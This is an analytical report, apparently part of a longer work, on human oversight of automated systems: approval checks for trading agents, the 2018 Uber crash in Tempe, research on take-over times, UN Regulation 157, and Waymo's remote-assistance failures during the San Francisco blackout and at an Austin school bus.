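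The firm would then have to show that reviewers actually consider the proposals they approve. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and checking whether the screen shows them what the action will affect and its consequences. Like *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, they also recommend planting known errors, which the firm should block before they take effect. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the firm must classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest.

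These measures would probably have exposed the weakness at Citigroup. The warning pop-up appeared at 08:56, and the first orders entered the execution system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both the pop-up and the final confirmation. To read all 711 warnings in that time, the trader would have had to read almost 18 a second. A firm that had logged such approvals over several months would have known that its pop-ups were a weak check, even if no order had yet gone wrong.

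Planted errors give more direct evidence, but a firm needs many of them. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 bad trades, or 70%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. Reviewers who meet a bad proposal every few minutes may stay more alert than they would in ordinary work, so it is better to spread the tests over months. It is also better to include errors that resemble real ones, such as a correct-looking number in the wrong field.

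The proposal is still untested as a whole. It draws on established research about how people supervise automation, but reports no trial in which firms with such profiles had fewer losses. It also sets no pass marks, so a firm would have to decide what catch rate is good enough for a given trade. Its most useful suggestion may be that an agent with no human approval can be safer than one that depends on an unreliable reviewer, if software blocks forbidden actions and the firm has tested what happens when the agent fails.

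When a reviewer does have time to consider a trade, the approval can include a limit. Instead of "buy 10,000 shares", the reviewer can approve buying up to 10,000 shares at no more than £10.05 each within the next ten minutes. The agent can then choose when to trade within those terms. If the reviewer answers late or the price jumps, the order expires rather than buying at a price nobody approved.

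## A driver as the emergency brake: the 2018 Uber crash and take-over requests

An automated car may have to brake within a second or two of recognising a hazard. Some designs leave that braking to a person in the driver's seat, who supervises the car and takes control if something goes wrong. Uber was testing cars this way on 18 March 2018, when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

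The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the last few seconds in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night, on a dry road with street lighting. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

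| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an "unknown object", and the system treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification changes to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object |
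| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The classification returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The wait ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
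| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of the woman.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The design also didn't allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators met them regularly and trained for them.

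The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but took another 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Uber later ran the same scene through newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That was Uber's own simulation, but it suggests that faulty prediction caused far more delay than anything that came afterwards.

### Why the car did not brake

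Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms, which would make the car manoeuvre violently to avoid something that wasn't there.

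The operator received no alert when the one-second delay began. If the hazard was still there when the delay ended, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It never braked hard just to make a crash less severe.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to an imminent collision. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The Volvo's brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

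With both kinds of automatic braking unavailable, the operator was the emergency brake. In effect she had only a veto.

Besides imposing the one-second wait, the software limited how quickly braking could build up. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. Under the limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the car had left. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun braking at once under that limit, it would still have reached the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later made the limit four times as high, which would have reduced that speed to the low twenties in mph. Any slowing would also have given her a little longer to walk clear.

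### The deadline test in Tempe

Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. It was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system recognised the emergency, which left less than a tenth of a second to start braking if it was to stop short of her. No person can respond that quickly, so a request for human help would have come too late even if the system had sent it at once.

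The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds later, too soon for the alert to be a likely cause. She had looked up about a second before impact and was probably reacting to what she saw.

An attentive operator could have done much better, because a person watching the road doesn't have to wait for the car to recognise a danger. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, allowing for the fact that the car was leaving a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped the car in time. That limit looks cautious, because the car entered the straight 243 feet from the impact point and needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves roughly 2.6 seconds before braking had to begin.

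Uber's arrangement could therefore have worked in this case, but only with an operator who was already looking at the road.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Operators had instructions to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. But the car's inward-facing camera showed that this operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

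Uneventful laps like that one can lead to what researchers call automation complacency. People monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails, so they are worse at noticing when it does. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites studies that found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task".

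The operator was also deliberately breaking the rules by streaming a show at work, so the crash is weak evidence of how quickly a diligent operator would tire of watching the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of people per car from two to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy.

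When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The camera system is a more direct remedy than another warning about phones because it checks attention while the person is working.

### How long a take-over takes

Many partially automated cars request that the driver take control when the automation reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on these requests, defines take-over time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. In that interval, the driver has to notice the request, look up, understand the traffic, choose a response, and move hands and feet into position.

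The largest set of measurements comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average take-over times, one for each group and set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, more than 13 times as long as the warning in Tempe.

Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more widely than these averages do. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

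To find out what lengthens a take-over, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
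| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a take-over far more than using a screen on the dashboard, partly because the driver has to free that hand before steering. The effect of practice makes these numbers harder to apply, because many experiments test the same people repeatedly, while a driver on the road may face a first take-over after months without one. The effect of the time budget is less worrying. Drivers who have longer take over more slowly, but they may be taking more care, since they use some of the time to check their mirrors and settle into position.

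The figure of 2.72 seconds should not be read as a safe allowance. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one, and that their results can't establish what time budget is safe. The averages are too low because they exclude drivers who never responded. Only five of the studies used real cars. Even so, the 2025 study *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2.72 seconds as the generally accepted minimum for regaining control safely.

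In its own tests on real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* measured how early two models issued a take-over request when they drifted out of their lane. The request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left the lane in one model and 0.47 seconds in the other. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late, as the driver in Tempe did.

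Newer evidence also includes faster responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* draws on 1,143 take-overs from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14. The review finds no single take-over time that researchers accept for all situations. The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds is a good reason to ask what the drivers in each dataset were doing before the request.

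Recent experiments give drivers much more time than the Tempe alert did. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h issues a take-over request 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. *Highly automated driving*, another simulator study from 2025, allows 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, including one in which anything under 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver and another in which 10 seconds was judged adequate.

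Sleeping drivers need longer to take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car raises the reclined seat, speaks to the driver and sounds a warning. If the driver hasn't taken over after 30 seconds, the car stops as a safe fallback. At 100 km/h it covers more than 800 metres in that time, so it can give 30 seconds' notice of a motorway exit that is already on the map, but not of a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

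### How the UN rules divide the work

A car's sensors limit how much warning it can give the driver. Uber's long-range radar reached 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in 5 seconds. If such a car detects a stationary obstacle at the edge of that range and immediately alerts the driver, the driver has less than the 7 seconds that researchers considered too short for a fully distracted person. A better alert won't give the driver more time, so the car has to deal with sudden hazards itself or drive more slowly.

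UN Regulation No. 157 divides the work this way. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed on motorway-type roads. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency writes in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the system "performs the driving task instead of the driver". The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which entered into force in January 2021.

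When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, the system issues a "transition demand", or take-over request, and keeps driving in the meantime. The lead time varies, but the request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event if the driver doesn't respond. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes without waiting for the driver. Uber's arrangement, by contrast, left the most urgent cases to the driver.

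The regulation also tries to keep emergencies rare. It sets a minimum following distance,

d = v × t,

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and t is a minimum gap in seconds, which the regulation specifies for different speeds. At 100 km/h, for example, a gap of 2 seconds would mean keeping 56 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must restore the gap without harsh braking unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre, according to the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces. The gap is a standing limit, and it gives the machine a larger time budget before anything has gone wrong.

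The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these rules, published amendments in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) that took effect in January 2023. The proposal raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and for the "minimal risk manoeuvre", the safe fallback (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in the 2.72 seconds a driver may take to respond.

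According to UNECE, the regulation requires the car's own displays to suspend films and other non-driving activities as soon as the system issues a transition demand, to speed up the driver's response. This requirement doesn't affect a driver's own phone, such as the one that was streaming a show in the Tempe crash.

A UNECE forum adopted UN rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. Under its notice, countries have six months to object before the regulation counts as adopted, so that can't happen before late January 2027.

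Under the new approach, the manufacturer must show that the system is safe enough by presenting a "safety case", a documented argument backed by evidence. A parallel set of global rules requires the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and calls for simulations, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Emergency braking is part of that task, so a design that leaves hard braking to a person in the front seat could hardly meet the requirement.

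### Braking wrongly or braking too late

Needless braking was a real problem for Uber, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the crash in Tempe, Uber's self-driving test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25, if any, followed needless braking, but the collisions show how easily a following driver can fail to stop.

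Waiting reduces false alarms, because some apparent hazards disappear on a second look, but it also leaves less distance for braking. At 43 mph a car travels 19 metres in a second. In Tempe, a second of full braking could have cut the car's speed by about 20 mph.

A simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the extra harm from waiting if it is, and F the harm from braking hard if it isn't. Braking at once is better if

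p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(H + F).

If waiting would do 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the hazard has more than about a 1% chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system designed to protect pedestrians may have to brake for many false alarms. At exactly that threshold, it would brake needlessly about 100 times for every real hazard. Passengers would not tolerate that for long, and drivers who could switch the system off probably would, so F has to include the protection lost afterwards.

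A car can alert the driver as soon as it begins checking a possible hazard, and brake moderately, rather than fully or not at all, while it checks. Uber's design did neither. One second of braking at 3 metres per second squared takes almost 7 mph off the speed, and the car can release the brakes if it finds no hazard.

Tests suggest that the Volvo's factory-fitted system could have prevented the Tempe crash or reduced the impact speed if it had not been switched off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, often because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

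Volvo ran that simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Physical tests support its result, though less precisely. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed in Tempe.

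These tests are good evidence that AEB can respond to a pedestrian in time. As the NTSB reports them, they don't measure how often the same equipment brakes unnecessarily on ordinary roads. A manufacturer would also need that figure to decide how readily a car should brake.

Uber's changes after the crash give a little evidence about false alarms. By December 2018, its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so the factory-fitted AEB could stay on while the car drove itself. Uber also shortened the one-second wait in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies.

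But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. From that speed the SUV can stop in about 7 metres, a third of the distance it needed in Tempe, so the software doesn't have to predict a pedestrian's path nearly as far ahead. We therefore can't infer from Uber's result how many false alarms the same software would have produced at 45 mph.

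## Robotaxis waiting for a human answer: San Francisco and Austin

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so its software has to do all the emergency braking. People still help with slower decisions, such as how to get past an unusual road closure. They provide this remote assistance by responding to the vehicle's queries, without driving it.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading US robotaxi company. In the winter of 2025–26, its remote assistance failed in two ways. During a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars sent questions that the answers came late. In Austin, Texas, a car received an answer while it was still waiting, but the answer was wrong.

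### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that test or operate driverless vehicles to describe their remote assistance. Their replies describe similar procedures. When the car's software can't interpret a scene confidently, it sends a question to an operations centre, sometimes with a proposed plan. An agent looks at images from the car's cameras and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. At the robotaxi developer Motional, for example, an agent might suggest two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car checks the suggestion against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.

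The car therefore stays in control, and the companies say it can reach safety without an answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answered a truck's request, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's agents may drive a car remotely, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, and says nobody has used it outside training.

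Each Waymo agent takes a question, answers it and returns to a general pool, rather than watching particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to emergency services, so not all are free for routine questions.

### Sending a question and answering it

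Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad, which are in the Philippines. The report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the figures that the other companies were willing to give:

| Company | Typical one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
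|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

*A dash means that the report gives no figure.*

Markey's office treats this spread as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has found an equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Delay is a bigger problem for a remote driver, who has to steer by an out-of-date picture, than for an agent asked whether a street is closed, who can answer correctly from a picture half a second old.

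Agents take far longer to decide than the signals take to travel. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from question to answer, including transmission and the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, moving the agent from Michigan to the Philippines would add 0.2 seconds, or about 4%. The wait would be longer if no agent were free.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a fair point about requests a car can resolve while it keeps driving, since waiting for an answer doesn't delay anyone. But Waymo and anyone judging whether 70 agents are enough also need to know how often a car stops and waits for a person.

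The replies contain even less information about accuracy, and none of the seven companies published the proportion of answers that were wrong. Waymo measures how correctly and how quickly its agents answer, and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but a share of interactions doesn't show how many there were.

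### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, the software also sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, that its cars wait until an agent has dealt with such a request, so remote assistance was an approval gate at those junctions.

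Waymo's filing and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give most of the timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
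| About 5:00 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 PM | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which then meets a disabled Waymo on its way |
| 5:32 PM | Dispatchers send firefighters to another fire, where a Waymo blocks an additional unit |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck vehicles |

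Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it.

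Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, so the 96% could include some very long ones. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to tell supervisors how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The authority's account also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, an average of almost two for each of the 829 cars in the area.

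According to the city's records, some of the delays held up other people. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Immobilised Waymos blocked city buses or trams in seven reported incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. Altogether, SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers these numbers too low because staff were too busy to record everything.

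Dispatchers who wanted a car moved also had to wait for a person. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that had delayed answers to its cars, so the hotline was least reliable when the most cars were stuck.

The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. The company could have known six months before the blackout that a larger emergency might overwhelm the hotline.

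### What the requests can and can't explain

Waymo's filing doesn't support attributing all 1,593 stops to unanswered requests, because the total includes cars that stopped for congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary obstacles such as a crowded merge. Waymo adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help at all without an expert reviewing each stop. The company has an interest in a low estimate, but it is probably right that the causes were mixed, since a car behind another stationary vehicle may have nowhere to go whatever an agent tells it.

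The fire crew at the substation encountered the stopped Waymo at 2:20 PM, more than two and a half hours before the surge, so the later backlog could not have stopped that car. The backlog is a more plausible cause of the ambulance delay, which began around the time answers slowed down. But the city reported only that the car involved was disabled, not whether it was waiting for confirmation.

Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith considered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the wireless network had failed or the cars had rejected everything the agents suggested. He also suspected that Waymo's systems sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed a backlog of requests, so a complete loss of communication is unlikely to have been the main cause. It has not said whether better sorting would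 have shortened the delays. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered may have mattered. Releasing the car at the front of a line can free the cars behind it, which cannot move until it does.

His more basic objection is to what a car does while it waits. Engineers classify a system as "level 4" if it can deal with its own failures without a person, and "level 3" if it relies on one to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3. Stopping there is a poor safety fallback, especially when an ambulance is behind the car.

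Waymo has a better fallback for cars that lose contact with remote assistance. According to its letter to Markey, they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December, as far as Waymo's account shows, most cars were still connected but had no answer. The fallback won't help cars in that situation unless a long wait also triggers it.

### How a shortage of agents becomes a long wait

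A simple model shows why delays can grow so quickly. Suppose that N cars each drive for T minutes, send a question, wait W minutes for an agent to become free, and then need s minutes of the agent's time. One full cycle takes T + W + s minutes, so the fleet sends N/(T + W + s) questions a minute. If c agents are free to work on these questions and never pause, they answer c/s a minute. Once every agent is busy, the two rates must be equal:

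N/(T + W + s) = c/s, and therefore W = N·s/c − T − s.

The following table uses the 829 cars that Waymo reported. It assumes that each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving (T = 5) and that an answer takes half a minute (s = 0.5).

| Free agents | Average wait (minutes) | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.4 | 59 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 279 |
| 35 | 6.3 | 444 |
| 20 | 15.2 | 609 |

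With 76 or more agents, there is enough capacity and the formula no longer applies. Cars would wait only when several questions happened to arrive together. The average wait is 25 seconds with 70 agents and 15 minutes with 20. With 20 agents, almost three quarters of the fleet is standing still.

The values of T and s are invented because Waymo publishes neither. The model also assumes that all 829 cars were on the road at once, although that figure counts every car that spent some time in the area. It further assumes that a person must answer every question. The staffing figure of 70 dates from February 2026, two months after the blackout, and those agents serve every city where Waymo operates, so the number free to help San Francisco could have been much smaller.

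The actual surge was probably milder than the bottom row. Twenty agents taking half a minute per answer would complete about 2,200 answers in the 55 minutes before the suspension, nearly all after waits of well over two minutes. That is more than the 1,593 stops of every kind that Waymo recorded in eleven hours. The table shows how such a queue behaves, but we can't use it to work out how many agents were on duty that evening.

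The model also leaves out the effect of waiting cars on other traffic. In the formula, a waiting car sends no further questions, which keeps the queue from growing without limit. On a real street, that car may block others, whose software then sends questions too. In effect, T gets shorter as W gets longer, which makes delays worse than the formula predicts.

In the 20-agent case, there are four ways to bring the wait back to almost nothing:

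- Waymo could find 56 more agents.
- It could take cars off the road until 220 remain.
- The agents could answer in about 7 seconds instead of 30.
- The cars could ask once every 20 minutes of driving instead of every five.

Extra agents would have little to do on most days, and Waymo would have to call them in within minutes. Removing cars works but takes time, and a car waiting at a junction can't drive home until somebody answers. Suspending the service at 5:55 PM therefore couldn't clear the streets at once, and the city's reports peaked afterwards. Agents who had to answer in seven seconds would have little time to look at the scene. Asking less often is the most attractive remedy, provided the cars make good decisions without the answers.

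The same formula shows why the request rate that the companies withheld matters so much. If 70 agents serve 3,000 cars and each answer takes half a minute, the agents fall behind once the average car needs an answer more than once every 21 minutes or so. Waymo's normal rate may be far below that, but outsiders can't tell. Even the normal rate wouldn't show whether the agents could keep up during a blackout, flood or earthquake, when many cars need answers at the same time.

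### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. It was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while it was loading students, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

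An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction stopped first. Three others then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, but nobody crashed.

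Markey's office questioned whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether high latency had given the agent outdated information. The office had criticised Waymo for employing agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of Waymo's remote assistance staff and hold Philippine licences. But this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. The NTSB doesn't say whether the agent had a US licence, but the agent probably did, since Waymo requires all its agents to have a driver's licence.

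Latency is an unlikely explanation too. The bus stood still with its signals on long enough for several vehicles to pass, so even a picture several seconds old would have shown the same thing. The agent could still have seen a frozen or unclear image. The NTSB has not published what appeared on the screen, how long the agent looked at it or how many questions the agent had already answered that morning.

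The mistake in Michigan shows that an agent in the US with a fast connection can give a dangerous answer to a simple question. But one mistake isn't enough to conclude that agents in the Philippines are equally accurate. To allow that comparison, Waymo would have to publish each centre's error rates on the same kinds of question.

Markey's office also asked why the car followed the answer. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, and this can work when the sensors detect the danger. In a video that Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. In Austin, however, the software asked because it was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it could not recognise that "No" was unsafe.

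A better design would keep the car stopped if one agent answered "Yes", but release it on a "No" only if a second agent agreed. The Waymo had already stopped, so waiting a few more seconds unnecessarily would do little harm, while passing a real school bus could kill a child. If each agent wrongly answered "No" 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. The real improvement would be smaller, since two people looking at the same unclear picture tend to make the same mistake. The second check would also take more of the agents' time, which would matter little on an ordinary morning but would lengthen the queue during a surge.

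Some of Waymo's trouble with school buses came from its software rather than from human agents. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes recall documents from December 2025 that describe an earlier fault. A car would stop for a bus, then drive on to clear the road if the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo said it had corrected this with an update by 17 November.

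By late January 2026, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began reviewing whether the update was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has said how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer.

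Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and points out that people in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. People clearly do pass stopped school buses often, and the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. But Austin also has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped school bus, and Waymo gives only a national figure of thousands of encounters a week for its own cars.

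### Waymo's changes and its critics' demands

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it decided to reduce them. Staff can now mark a whole region as having lost power, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of the outage and send fewer requests before crossing. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. The company told the San Francisco hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

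Marking a region replaces many approvals with one decision, which saves the most time when the questions are all alike. In the formula, it makes T longer without adding staff. A mistake can then affect several cars, so a person should be able to cancel the marking quickly. Waymo has published no test of how the cars perform with a marked region. The four-way-stop rule itself has better support because the cars had already crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, though Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

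Critics want robotaxis to be prepared for emergencies that aren't marked on a map. Two of them spoke to Reuters for *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), published by Cyprus Mail. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal regulation to ensure backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Backup staff would help with a surge in questions from the cars, but an earthquake might also cut the wireless connection, and the cars would then need to clear the road without human help.

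San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Under its proposal, companies would consult local emergency services about the plans and test them in exercises, on the road if requested. They would also have to tell local authorities how many stops their cars made, where, and for how long. Waymo opposed using the CPUC's rulemaking for this, and said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission should address there. The city has the stronger case, because an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and a hotline had already failed in June. Its request for the length of each stop is particularly useful, because 96% of stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the data would show whether those stops had lasted two minutes or half an hour.

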